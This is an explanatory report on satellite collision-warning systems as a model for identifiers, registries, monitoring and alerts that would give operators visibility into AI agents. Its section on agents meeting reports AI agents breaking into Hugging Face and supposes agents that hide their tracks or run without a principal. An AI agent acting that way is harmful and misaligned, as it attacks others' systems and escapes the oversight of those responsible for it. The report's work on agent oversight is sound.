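# Shared registries and collision-style warning systems for AI agents: what satellite tracking can teach

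## Satellite collision warning and the idea of copying it for AI agents

Satellite collision warning means tracking objects in orbit, predicting which ones will pass close to each other, and warning their operators in time to act. It now connects companies that compete for customers and states that distrust each other's militaries. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software with little supervision. Many agents now work for different people and companies on the open internet, where they encounter each other. The proposal is that operators would get a similar view of one another's agents by sharing identifiers (references that pick out particular agents), registries (lists that operators fill in by declaring their agents) and alerts (messages that warn another operator of a danger).

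### From a radar echo to a manoeuvre

Surveillance networks regularly track about 47,360 objects in orbit, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026). About 15,800 working satellites share space with dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments. Even small pieces are dangerous because of their speed. A one-centimetre piece of aluminium striking at 14 kilometres per second releases about as much energy as a small hand grenade, according to D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025) in *Space Safety and Sustainability*.

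Collision warning starts with radars and telescopes. Radars send out radio waves and detect the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Telescopes collect the sunlight that objects reflect. They need dark, clear skies, but they measure angles precisely and suit the highest orbits (Tsyrulneva, 2026, *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia*). Much of the world relies on the US military's Space Surveillance Network, a global set of radars and telescopes.

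Analysts calculate an object's orbit from repeated sightings and add the object to a catalogue. The US first kept its catalogue for missile defence, because it had to be able to tell satellites from incoming missiles. Collision checks came later. In its collision avoidance handbook, NASA (2026) dates the present process to the Space Shuttle's return to flight after the 1986 Challenger accident.

No organisation has enough sensors to keep a satellite in view continuously (Silverstein, 2023, *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*). Computer models fill the gaps by calculating how forces such as gravity, air drag and the pressure of sunlight will move each object. Each predicted position therefore comes with a stated uncertainty, the covariance, which grows the further ahead the model predicts. Models based on radar sightings also cannot account for thruster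 burns that an operator has planned but not yet made. Operators can supply this information by sending an ephemeris, a table of the satellite's predicted positions over time that includes planned manoeuvres. NASA recommends that operators of satellites in low orbits send one at least daily, covering the next seven days.

The next step is screening, in which software compares the predicted paths and finds the pairs that will come close. Engineers call a predicted close approach a conjunction. US military staff run this comparison one to three times a day. A civilian service, the US Commerce Department's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), is taking over the work for civil and commercial operators. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026) lists six routine screenings a day. Two compare every object in the catalogue with every other, and the other four compare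 a selection of satellites with the whole catalogue.

When screening finds a conjunction, the service issues a conjunction data message (CDM), the standard message that gives operators the predicted time and distance of the pass and the uncertainty of the prediction. The US military service leaves it to the satellite's operator, or a specialist the operator hires, to judge the risk and decide what to do. Operators usually respond to a serious risk by moving the satellite. NASA also lists turning it to change its drag, or sending its planned path to the other operator so that the other satellite can move out of the way. If both satellites can move, the two operators have to agree which one will, and D'Amico and colleagues report that they often do this by email.

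Silverstein divides conjunctions into those between two working satellites, those between a satellite and a piece of debris, and those between two pieces of debris, where little can be done except watch. A meeting between AI agents is most like the first kind, since each side has someone who can change course. An agent that nobody controls any longer would be closer to debris.

The system handles a large number of collision risks. Britain's National Space Operations Centre recorded 1,186 risks to UK-licensed satellites in October 2026, up from 1,049 in September (Military Technologies, *UK space operations centre reports steady risks and more collision warnings*, 2026). Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year (Pultarova, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, 2026).

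### What observers find and what operators declare

Radar can track a satellite even if its operator wants to hide it, which specialists call non-cooperative tracking. In 2007, after running a radar named Graves for 16 months, the French defence ministry said it had found 20 to 30 satellites in low orbit that were missing from the published US catalogue. *French Say 'Non' to U.S. Disclosure of Secret Satellites*, a Space.com article, quotes a French official as saying the Americans replied that anything outside the catalogue did not exist. The official noted that "some of these non-existent objects have solar arrays." France planned to offer silence about American satellites if the United States stopped publishing the orbits of sensitive French ones.

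Amateurs can do some of this too. When France launched its three CERES military satellites in 2021, the public US catalogue gave an orbit for the rocket's upper stage but withheld the satellites' orbits. A group of hobby observers listed all three, according to The Space Review's *Another technique to identify “unknown” satellites*. They also follow objects they cannot name, since tracking shows where an object is and where it will be tomorrow but does not by itself show who owns it.

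Ownership is the business of a registry, which gets its entries from declarations. The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which entered into force in 1976, obliges the launching state to report each object to the UN Secretary-General "as soon as practicable". The state must give:

- the name of the launching state or states;
- a designator or registration number;
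- the date and place of launch;
- the basic shape and tilt of the orbit;
- the object's general function.

The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) keeps the resulting register. UNOOSA says registration helps answer the question "who owns what in space?", which matters because states bear international responsibility and liability for their space objects.

Nobody could run a collision warning service from this register. The convention does not require states to keep the orbital figures current, and many objects are never registered. According to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, about 88% of satellites and other spacecraft were registered as of July 2025. In *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani counted 469 unregistered payloads among the 7,575 launched up to the end of 2016. They could count them only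 because independent records show what has been launched. The drafters of the convention foresaw the problem. Under Article VI, if a state cannot identify an object that has damaged its property or may be hazardous, other states, particularly those with tracking facilities, must help as far as feasible.

Warning services combine satellite paths from the catalogue with contact details from operators. NASA asks operators to keep those details up to date and to make sure that someone is reachable around the clock. If nobody can reach a satellite's owner, the warning can't be delivered, even if the satellite's track is perfect.

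### AI agents and why they now meet

An AI agent's operator is the firm, agency or person that runs it and can change what it does. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If a traveller asks an agent on an AI company's service to book a holiday, the company is the operator and the traveller is the principal. Someone who downloads a model and runs an agent on a home computer for their own purposes is both.

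*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree. An image classifier ranks near the bottom because it only produces an answer for a person to use. A language model that can use outside tools ranks higher because it can buy a ticket or send an email itself. At the time, agents still struggled with simple tasks, and much of the paper looks ahead to wider use. Agents are now widely used. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a report from Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many sites, that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700%. These figures don't measure how often agents deal with one another.

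Still, it is easy to see where agents of different operators would meet, and shopping is one place. Hadfield and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 42% of consumers would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category, and online shops are adapting to agents as customers. Once sellers use agents too, a purchase becomes a transaction between two agents. Two people's calendar assistants may agree on a meeting time without either person checking. A coding agent may submit a change to a shared software library, where another company's agent reviews or installs it.

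Automated systems have interacted in financial trading for much longer. Chan and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices, as a case where trading algorithms set off destabilising feedback loops. The trouble came from the interaction between programs, so inspecting any one program alone could have missed it. That lesson carries over to today's agents, although the trading programs were far simpler.

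Meetings can also be hostile. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents could eventually be traced to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that a future attacker could cover its tracks, or that an AI system with no principal might run on poorly monitored computers.

### Three ways to see what agents are doing

Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they assess three kinds of measures that could provide it.

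An agent identifier shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction. It might be a line of data sent with a request to a bank's software. Some identifiers also specify which agent it is and link to further information, such as who operates it and what security tests it has passed. Suppose people complain to a regulator about an agent that runs financial scams. If the agent's transactions include this kind of identifier, the regulator can look up the company that runs the agent and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down.

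Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, mostly with software, and intervening when something looks wrong. An operator could pause an unusually large payment until the principal approves it, much as banks freeze a card when they suspect fraud. Monitoring can also cover groups of agents, because thousands moving money quickly between accounts at once could overload a system, even though one agent doing so may be harmless.

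Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened. Monitoring does not require logs. The paper contrasts a filter that deletes abusive messages immediately with a stored chat history. The difference matters a great deal to business customers with confidential information.

These measures depend mainly on the company that runs the agent, which can see everything the agent receives and sends, while the provider of a tool or website sees only its own part of the exchange. Chan and colleagues accept that the basic scheme does not cover people who run agents on their own hardware, and they look to providers of computing power and online services to fill some of the gap. Developers can design agents to log their own activity automatically and in detail, but *Governing AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, finds that visibility is still limited,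 partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring.

A CDM can arrive days before the event it concerns, whereas an agent identifier helps during or after an interaction, monitoring catches a problem while it is under way, and a log helps afterwards. The closest equivalent to an ephemeris would be a broader activity record in which an operator also declares what its agent intends to do next.

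### The argument in five premises

The case for copying the orbital system is an argument by analogy. Shared tracking and warnings help satellite operators, even rivals, avoid collisions. If the conditions that make this possible also hold for AI agents, then shared identifiers, registries and alerts should give agent operators similar visibility. The argument needs five premises.

1. **Each agent has a name that leads to someone responsible.** For satellites, a catalogue number picks out the object, and registries and contact lists lead to its owner.
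2. **Others can observe the agent even if its operator is silent.** Radar does this for satellites above a certain size.
3. **Someone can predict dangerous encounters in time.** Screening finds conjunctions days ahead, and everyone agrees that a collision is the thing to avoid.
4. **A warning reaches someone able to act.** A CDM is useful if an operator reads it and the satellite can move.
5. **Operators gain enough from sharing to take part.** A collision can destroy both satellites and leave debris in the way of everyone else, so even a rival has a reason to send its planned path.

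Some uses of the system don't need all five premises. Tracing an agent after it has done harm depends mostly on the first premise and good records. Warning an operator before the harm requires much more, and a gap anywhere between the first sighting and the operator's decision can make the warning worthless. Because each premise can fail while the others hold, this report tests each one separately below, using cases involving AI agents.

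Satellite collision warning relies on names, contact lists and incentives, which people could in principle set up for software as they did for spacecraft. It also relies on observation and prediction, which depend heavily on physics because satellites unavoidably reflect radar, and between manoeuvres gravity and drag largely determine their paths. It is much less obvious what could make software similarly observable and predictable.

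## How a predicted close approach becomes a warning

Screening software needs each object's predicted path, the uncertainty of that path, and the object's size. TraCSS, the US civilian service, uses a predicted path, called an ephemeris, for every object in the catalogue and adds the ones that operators send in. The uncertainty is given as a covariance, which describes the likely error in each direction. The error is usually largest along the direction of travel, because a small mistake in estimating drag makes an object arrive early or late. Sizes come from a NASA list and from operators, according to the Office of Space Commerce.

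The United States publishes compact orbit descriptions called two-line elements, which anyone can download, but NASA advises against using them for collision checks because they are not accurate enough.

### Finding the pairs that will come close

A catalogue of 47,000 objects contains about 1.1 billion pairs. Nearly all of these pairs can never meet, and simple geometry can rule them out before any detailed calculation. A satellite that stays between 540 and 560 kilometres up cannot hit one that never drops below 700 kilometres. If two orbits overlap in height but lie in different planes, the objects can meet only near the line where the planes cross. They are safe if their paths are at well-separated heights there. Even if the paths cross, the two objects may always pass the crossing at different times. Each filter needs a margin for error because the predicted orbits are uncertain.

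For the pairs that remain, the software moves an imaginary box along one object's path and picks out anything that enters it. For objects whose orbits dip below 500 kilometres, TraCSS allows 0.4 kilometres vertically, 44 along the path and 51 to the side, and checks five days ahead. Between 750 and 1,200 kilometres, where thinner air makes paths easier to predict, both horizontal distances shrink to 12 kilometres. In high orbits, the software allows 24.5 kilometres in every direction and checks ten days ahead.

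The next step is to find the time of closest approach. Most passes are so fast that both objects move in almost straight lines while they are near each other. If μ is the position of one object relative to the other at time zero, and v is its relative velocity, the distance between them is smallest at t = −(μ·v)/(v·v) (Elkantassi and Davison, 2021, *Space Oddity?*). An object 70 kilometres away and closing almost head-on at 14 kilometres per second reaches its closest approach about five seconds later. The distance between the two objects at that moment is the miss distance.

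The service puts the result into a CDM. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), which sets common data formats for space missions, published the standard for these messages in June 2013, according to CCSDS's *Blue Books*. The Office of Space Commerce's *Recommendation on TraCSS CDM Fields* (2024) lists the main contents:

- the identity of the two objects;
- the time of closest approach;
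- the miss distance;
- the relative position and velocity at that time;
- the position and velocity of each object at that time;
- the covariance of those figures;
- the probability of collision.

The common format lets organisations with different methods issue warnings that an operator can read in the same way. Because the message includes the positions and the covariance, an operator can recalculate the probability itself. TraCSS sends full CDMs only to the operators of the satellites involved. An operator considering a move can submit the planned path privately and find out within minutes whether it would create another conjunction.

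### Calculating the probability of collision

Miss distance alone is a poor guide to danger. A predicted miss of 200 metres is comfortable if the prediction is accurate to within 20 metres, but worrying if it is accurate only to within 100. According to Hejduk, Snow and Newman's *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, researchers supporting the Space Shuttle had worked out a way to combine distance and uncertainty by 1992.

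The method reduces the encounter to two dimensions, using a plane through the satellite at right angles to the relative motion. A circle on this plane, centred on the satellite, has radius R, the sum of the two objects' radii. The objects collide if the centre of the other object passes through the circle. The tracking data do not fix exactly where that centre will cross the plane, so the prediction is a probability distribution centred a distance d from the satellite. The probability of collision is the share of that distribution inside the circle.

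Suppose the blur is a bell curve with the same spread σ in both directions. Its density at distance d is exp(−d²/2σ²)/(2πσ²). Multiplying this by the area of the circle, πR², gives a simple approximation:

P ≈ (R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The pass is quick, so the paths are straight, the uncertainty stays constant and errors in velocity do not matter.
- Both objects are spheres.
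- Position errors follow a normal distribution, and the covariance describes them correctly.
- The uncertainty is equal in both directions across the sheet.
- R is much smaller than σ, so the blur is almost even across the circle.

Operational software avoids the last two assumptions by allowing an elliptical blur and adding up the density across the whole circle, which takes less than a thousandth of a second. The assumption of a quick pass holds for most conjunctions, but it can fail in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where objects may drift slowly past each other.

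If R is 10 metres, d is 200 metres and σ is 100 metres, then R²/2σ² is 0.005, the exponential term is about 0.135, and P is about 6.8 in 10,000. Operators commonly act at 1 in 10,000, so this conjunction would warrant a manoeuvre. If the tracking is ten times worse and σ is 1,000 metres, the exponential term rises to 0.98, but R²/2σ² falls to 0.00005 and P drops to about 0.5 in 10,000. The worse data have put P below the threshold for action, even though the predicted miss distance is the same.

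| Uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.5 in 10,000 | No |
| 500 m | 1.8 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 141 m | 9.2 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 100 m | 6.8 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 50 m | 0.07 in 10,000 | No |

Engineers call this effect dilution. The probability is low when the data are very good, because nearly all of the blur sits close to the predicted miss and away from the circle. It is also low when the data are very poor, because the blur spreads so widely that little of it can fall inside any small circle. In this simplified case the probability peaks when σ is d/√2, or 141 metres here.

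A typical conjunction moves down the table as time passes. It appears about seven days ahead with a large σ and a low probability. New sightings then shrink σ, so the probability climbs to a peak and, if the objects are going to miss, drops sharply. Dilution is therefore most harmful if σ is still large when the operator has to decide. For the NASA missions that Hejduk and colleagues studied, that decision usually comes about two days before closest approach.

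### The dispute over false confidence

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) argued that dilution makes the usual probability unsafe as a measure of risk. In the simplified formula, the probability for a given σ is highest when the prediction is a dead-centre hit, where it equals R²/2σ². If R is 10 metres and σ is 1,000 metres, that maximum is 0.5 in 10,000. With that much uncertainty, no prediction could reach the usual threshold, even if the two objects were heading straight for each other.

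NASA's analysts at the time marked an event as high-risk when the collision probability exceeded 4.4 in 10,000. Balch and colleagues calculated how often this threshold would catch a head-on collision. It would catch 91.2% of them when the uncertainty, σ, was ten times the combined radius, 64.8% at twenty times, and none beyond about 34 times. For a combined radius of five metres, that last limit is about 170 metres, and uncertainties of hundreds of metres are normal.

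"Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem" also proves a more general theorem about any method that uses an ordinary probability density to describe uncertainty about a fixed quantity. For any level of belief and any frequency, both short of 100%, there is some false statement to which the method gives at least that much belief at least that often. The short proof uses a region around the true value so small that the density puts almost no probability inside it. The statement that the true value lies outside the region is false, but it gets nearly all of the probability. Many such statements are of no practical interest, but in conjunction analysis the small region is the collision circle, and the false statement is that the satellites will miss.

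Other statisticians accepted much of the diagnosis but proposed different remedies. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated two satellites that were only just on course to collide. As they added noise, the standard method's confidence in a miss rose. Their alternative, a confidence distribution, sets confidence levels by how often the method would be wrong over many repeated measurements. It gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of the simulated cases.

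Elkantassi and Davison argue that dilution is not a paradox. The objects either will or will not collide, so the true probability is one or zero, and the calculated figure is just an estimate that behaves oddly when the data are noisy. But they find that the estimate tends to be too low, because random errors are more likely to move the predicted position away from the satellite than towards it. If the true miss distance is 200 metres and σ is 100 metres, the predicted distance will typically be about 245 metres. They recommend estimating the miss distance instead, with a range showing how far off the estimate could be.

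In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) tested the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 with the same R and σ as the first worked example, 10 and 100 metres. They generated 10,000 predictions for objects on course for a dead-centre hit, and about 2% of the predictions gave a probability below the threshold. An operator who took the threshold to be the chance of wrongly dismissing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of about 200. Carpenter and colleagues prefer to dismiss a conjunction only if the prediction would be very surprising for objects that were going to collide. In tests based on 19,317 recorded encounters, this approach separated hits from misses better than the usual probability did.

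Hejduk and colleagues, writing for NASA's collision risk programme, agreed that a low probability from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. They compared such data to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but only because any two cars seldom are. But they rejected the idea that operators should therefore move the satellite. A manoeuvre can go wrong and interrupts the satellite's work, so they thought the evidence had to justify it. They also pointed out that the catalogue then covered only about 5% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite. Operators already accept the risk from the rest, so it would be odd to demand large manoeuvres whenever the data on a tracked object are vague.

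Both sides can be right about the numbers. Among 100,000 conjunctions like the second worked example, each with a collision probability of 0.5 in 10,000, about five will end in a collision if the assumptions behind that figure hold. The risk in each case is low, but using the usual threshold would miss all five. The two sides disagree about how many unnecessary manoeuvres are worth making to prevent those five collisions.

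Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, used NASA's conjunction records from October 2018 to December 2023 to estimate how often the usual rule and two more cautious ones would trigger action. The first cautious rule shrinks the uncertainty until the probability peaks and acts on the peak value. The second, which Balch and colleagues suggested, acts whenever the 3σ uncertainty region around the predicted position touches the collision circle. The table shows events per satellite per year, judged one day before closest approach.

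| Rule for acting | Orbits at 600–800 km | Orbits at 350–500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated probability above 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Extra events if the operator uses the peak probability | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Uncertainty margin touches the collision circle | 78 | 247 |

Using the peak probability seems practical, but the margin rule would require some satellites to maneuver two days out of three, which few missions could tolerate. NASA's specialists therefore have a strong case against the margin rule, but that case doesn't show that the usual probability, which operators use almost everywhere, literally measures risk. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up these probabilities may not give the true long-term collision rate, because the calculation rests on a questionable hidden assumption.

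### Where operators set the threshold

An operator can also compensate for dilution by acting at a much lower probability. SpaceX (2026), in a report to the US communications regulator, gives Starlink's threshold as 3 in 10,000,000, more than 300 times lower than the industry standard of 1 in 10,000. At Starlink's threshold, the worked example with σ of 1,000 metres would lead to a manoeuvre. With a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of zero, the probability would fall below that threshold only if σ were more than about 13 kilometres.

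Acting cautiously requires many manoeuvres. Starlink satellites made 207,152 between December 2025 and May 2026, a rate of about 36 a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. About ten a day, or 1,809 in total, were to avoid a single satellite, Tiantie Keji, which belongs to another operator. Hejduk and Snow's figure for NASA satellites in low orbits was about eight events a year at the usual threshold. The comparison gives only a rough idea of how many manoeuvres caution adds, because the satellites fly in different orbits and SpaceX also moves some of them on the basis of miss distance alone.

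In almost all of these cases, no collision would have happened even without the manoeuvre. SpaceX can tolerate the unnecessary manoeuvres because its satellites plan and carry them out themselves. The same threshold would be much harder to accept for a science mission that has to stop observing each time it moves. Some operators therefore set one probability threshold for monitoring an event and a higher one for manoeuvring. In 2017, NASA's rule of thumb was to watch any event with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000,000 as potentially serious, though a manoeuvre required a much higher probability (Hejduk and Pachura, *Screening Volume Sizing*, 2017).

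Balch and colleagues argue that no single threshold gives consistent protection, because the share of real collisions a threshold catches depends on the quality of the data, which differs for every close approach. Lowering the threshold therefore does not fully resolve their objection.

### One pair of objects, two probabilities

Analysts can also disagree about the probability of a collision. In April 2021 the European Union's tracking service estimated that a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket body had a one-in-five chance of colliding. Other analysts put the chance at one in fifty, Silverstein reports. Neither object could manoeuvre, so people could only wait, and the two passed safely. The safe pass doesn't show which estimate was right, because both made it the likely outcome.

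Silverstein does not say what caused this gap, but he describes how such gaps arise. Analysts may use different sightings and different values for forces such as the pressure of sunlight. Many also keep their software secret, so outsiders cannot check why two results differ. Suppose two analysts agree that R is 10 metres and d is 200 metres, but one puts σ at 100 metres and the other at 50. The formula then gives probabilities that differ by a factor of about 100, and only the first analyst will recommend moving.

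In April 2021 both estimates were far above 1 in 10,000, so if either object had been able to move, the disagreement would probably not have changed the decision. Disagreement matters more when the estimates fall on either side of an operator's threshold. Testing everyone's software on the same problem can help narrow such gaps. The Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* page describes a public set of test data with an answer key, which any warning service can use to check its calculations.

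### What makes orbits predictable

For all these disputes, analysts can usually identify a dangerous pass days before it happens. Four properties of orbits make this possible.

The physics of orbits is well known. Gravity dominates, and engineers can model the smaller forces. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues write in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that most predictions for dead satellites and debris are stable. In low orbits, drag is the main source of prediction error because solar activity changes the density of the upper atmosphere.

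Satellites also make few manoeuvres that others cannot learn about in advance, and debris makes none. This matters because an unannounced manoeuvre can make a good prediction worthless. Starlink satellites often adjust their orbits daily, but SpaceX includes the planned burns in the ephemerides it shares. The satellites review their plans about every ten minutes, but once on station they normally fix routine burns 12 hours ahead, after which only collision avoidance can change the plan.

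Five to ten days' notice leaves time for more sightings, several updated CDMs and a conversation between operators. An operator can wait for better data and still move the satellite in time.

Finally, everyone agrees on what counts as harm. A collision happens if the miss distance is no greater than the combined radius of the two objects. Chinese, American and European analysts can all use that definition, even if they trust different data and accept different levels of risk. Because the definition depends only on distance, one formula can cover both a weather satellite and a rocket body. An encounter between AI agents, however, can go wrong in many ways that can't be measured as a distance.

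## Why rival satellite operators share data

Before 2009, satellite operators often could not get good collision predictions. States reported their launches to the United Nations, but the US military kept its most accurate orbital data to itself, and companies knew little about their competitors' planned manoeuvres. Free warnings for operators in general and large-scale sharing of flight plans came mainly after two satellites collided in 2009.

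### The limits of the UN register

The UN General Assembly first called on states to report their launches in 1961. The Registration Convention later made this a treaty obligation, and its main purpose was legal. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. *The need to improve registration practices* (Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) explains that several states may take part in one launch, but only one of them can register the object.

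The United States and the Soviet Union both took part in the United Nations registration convention despite their Cold War rivalry. By June 2024 the United States had registered 9,621 objects, the Soviet Union and Russia 3,706, and China 733. The convention requires little information from them. The four orbital figures they must provide do not show where a satellite is on its orbit at any given moment.

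The entries also arrive late. China's rules allow up to 60 days to forward a domestic registration to the UN, and ESA allows itself a month after launch, whereas operators usually learn of a conjunction about a week ahead. Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because when one rocket releases a hundred small satellites, their operators may need weeks or months to work out which object is theirs. The US military adds objects to its own catalogue without waiting for the registrations.

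The registered share of satellites and other spacecraft has also been falling. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues put it at about 90% in mid-2024, and UNOOSA put it at about 85% in early 2026. Large constellations are a likely reason, because states and the UN struggle to process so many entries.

### The Iridium–Cosmos collision

On 10 February 2009 Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one. Both broke apart and left debris in low orbit.

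A free service on the website CelesTrak had listed the close pass for days, using the compact orbit descriptions that the United States publishes, but an operator could have done little with that list. CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* reports that the predicted miss distance was 117 metres on 6 February and 1,243 metres a day later, and that it ranged up to 1.8 kilometres over the week. At least one other object was predicted to pass closer to Iridium 33 than Cosmos 2251 was. An operator that moved its satellites on evidence like this would have been moving them all the time, usually unnecessarily.

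The US military had better data in its High Accuracy Catalog. Shepperd writes in *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251* that the catalog was good enough to assess collisions between well-tracked objects, but that the public had no access to it. An article in The Space Review argues that the military could have warned Iridium. But the military checked only a limited list of satellites, and seems to have stopped providing warnings for Iridium's fleet at some point.

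Shepperd, who works for Iridium, adds that even the accurate catalogue was not enough to assess the risk to a satellite that manoeuvres, because it left out the operator's own measurements. The military had good data on the dead satellite, but Iridium knew most about the live one, so a reliable warning would have needed data from both.

The collision led to changes in policy. The US military now screens satellites for both American and foreign operators and sends them warnings free of charge. It also publishes orbital data on a website, Space-Track. One industry representative told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the military had become "the Call Center for Space Safety for the whole world."

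The service extends to China, though experts interviewed by Silverstein in 2023 complained that communication was one-way. The United States sent data to its Chinese counterparts but got no confirmation that it had reached the right people and no invitation to deal with the risk together. Industry experts still wanted the messages to continue.

### Companies and Europe pool their own data

Three companies that compete to sell satellite communications, Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES, founded the Space Data Association in 2009. Members send it their satellites' positions and planned manoeuvres, and it screens them for close approaches. Manoeuvre plans can be commercially sensitive. A satellite drifting to a new position in high orbit, for example, may show that its owner is about to serve a new region. Members therefore sign a legal agreement that allows them to use one another's data only for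 agreed purposes such as flight safety.

Europe built a public alternative, the European Union's Space Surveillance and Tracking partnership, under a framework agreed in 2014. By 2023, more than 190 civil, security and commercial operators could use its services. The partnership also gives them a portal where the operators in a conjunction can agree on what to do, which the American military service did not offer in the same form. European governments wanted safer orbits, but Silverstein finds that they also wanted to be able to act in space without depending on someone else's data.

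China similarly leads a telescope network with its partners through the Asia-Pacific Space Cooperation Organization. The network began in 2012 with sites in Iran, Pakistan and Peru. Much of the sharing between states happens inside political blocs. Friendly systems have closer links. The European partnership and the US Commerce Department, for example, have published a joint study on exchanging operational information.

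### Why the sharing lasts

The most obvious cause is the loss that a collision and its debris would inflict on everyone, rivals included.

This explains why operators might want to share, but the danger existed long before 2009 and had led to little sharing. Operators also don't all feel the danger equally. Silverstein expects the operator of a crewed spacecraft to tolerate less risk than a university flying a cheap small satellite. An operator that doesn't share its flight paths faces the same debris as everyone else, but it can leave other operators to move out of the way. SpaceX says its Starlink satellites encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026).

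American policy explains the timing better. The United States already ran a network of radars for military reasons, so giving away collision warnings cost it much less than building a system from nothing would have cost anyone else. Before the collision, the military screened selectively and Iridium got no warning. Afterwards, it screened widely and warned operators in general. The comparison is imperfect because the collision also frightened operators. But fear alone would have left them with the same public data, which was too poor to single out Cosmos 2251.

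Relying on a military also created distrust. Some of the operators Silverstein interviewed assumed that a military service would leave out its own secret satellites. One industry leader worried that a government instruction about such a satellite would be urgent but imprecise. Experts from rising space powers feared that tracking data could help someone aim a weapon at their satellites. Western experts replied that any state able to attack a satellite probably has far better military sensors already. These suspicions give governments a reason to pay for their own sensors, so American dominance probably did more to start the sharing than it does to sustain it now.

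The CCSDS published the standard conjunction data message four years after the collision, too late for it to be the original reason operators shared data, but its common format has since made sharing easier. The best evidence that the format matters comes from tasks it does not cover, such as agreeing on a response to a warning. Silverstein found that operators often relied on emails, phone calls and even fax machines for this, with no guarantee that the right person would see the message in time. Many used personal contacts to find out whom to call, and nearly all of his interviewees wanted better channels.

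Operators probably also share their satellites' positions because doing so reveals little that radar can't already detect. SpaceX publishes Starlink's predicted paths every hour, and its competitors can read them. Operators are more reluctant to share information beyond the path. Some interviewees thought a full system should include details such as the condition of a satellite's propulsion, which others may consider sensitive. AI companies would face a harder choice, since an agent's activity records can expose customers' confidential business.

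None of these causes can be enough by itself, because some operators do not share data with SpaceX even though they would lose little secrecy, can use the standard format, and can get free government warnings. For some of them, the effort of producing a good ephemeris every day may outweigh a benefit that goes largely to others.

### Stargaze and its condition for joining

SpaceX has tried to change that calculation by offering something in return. In January 2026 it announced Stargaze, a tracking service that uses the star trackers its satellites already carry. These cameras photograph the stars to determine which way the satellite is facing, and they also capture other satellites and debris as moving points of light.

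According to SpaceX's *Stargaze* announcement, nearly 30,000 star trackers make about 30 million sightings a day. Software combines these sightings to calculate each object's orbit and predict its path. A screening platform then compares the predictions and sends out CDMs within minutes instead of the usual several hours. Conventional sensors leave longer gaps between sightings, when a satellite can manoeuvre unnoticed. SpaceX says Stargaze caught one such manoeuvre in late 2025 with five hours to spare.

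Stargaze is free, but operators have to submit their satellites' ephemerides to receive warnings, which are based on Stargaze's sightings and the paths that other participants have submitted. More than a dozen operators tried the platform during a closed test. SpaceX opened it to outside operators on 25 August 2026, according to *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026), an article in SmallSat News. These operators have to supply precise satellite-navigation positions and their schedule of planned manoeuvres.

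The rule gives each operator a self-interested reason to share data that mostly helps others. An operator that stays out misses fast warnings about objects that ground sensors observe only occasionally. The rule also makes the service better as it grows, because data on each new member's planned manoeuvres improves the warnings that existing members receive.

However, the penalty for not sharing data is mild. Operators that don't share can still get free government warnings, and Starlink's own paths are public. Withholding warnings from them would be risky, because an operator without warnings is more likely to hit another satellite, possibly one whose owner shared everything. So it works better to reserve faster, more accurate warnings for operators that share than to restrict basic safety warnings.

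It is too early to say whether the condition has persuaded many operators to share. SpaceX's figure of about half dates from October 2026, only six weeks after the opening, and most of the encounters it covers probably happened before the opening.

### Who should pay for warnings

The United States has been arguing about who should pay for free collision warnings. In June 2018 President Trump signed Space Policy Directive 3, which assigned public collision warnings to the Commerce Department so that the military could concentrate on defence. This led to the department's warning system, TraCSS. Richard DalBello, who ran the Office of Space Commerce under President Biden, says the directive came without money and that funding for TraCSS arrived only in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adjusts as Commerce Cuts Space Traffic Management Program*. Test users got a first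 version of TraCSS in September 2024.

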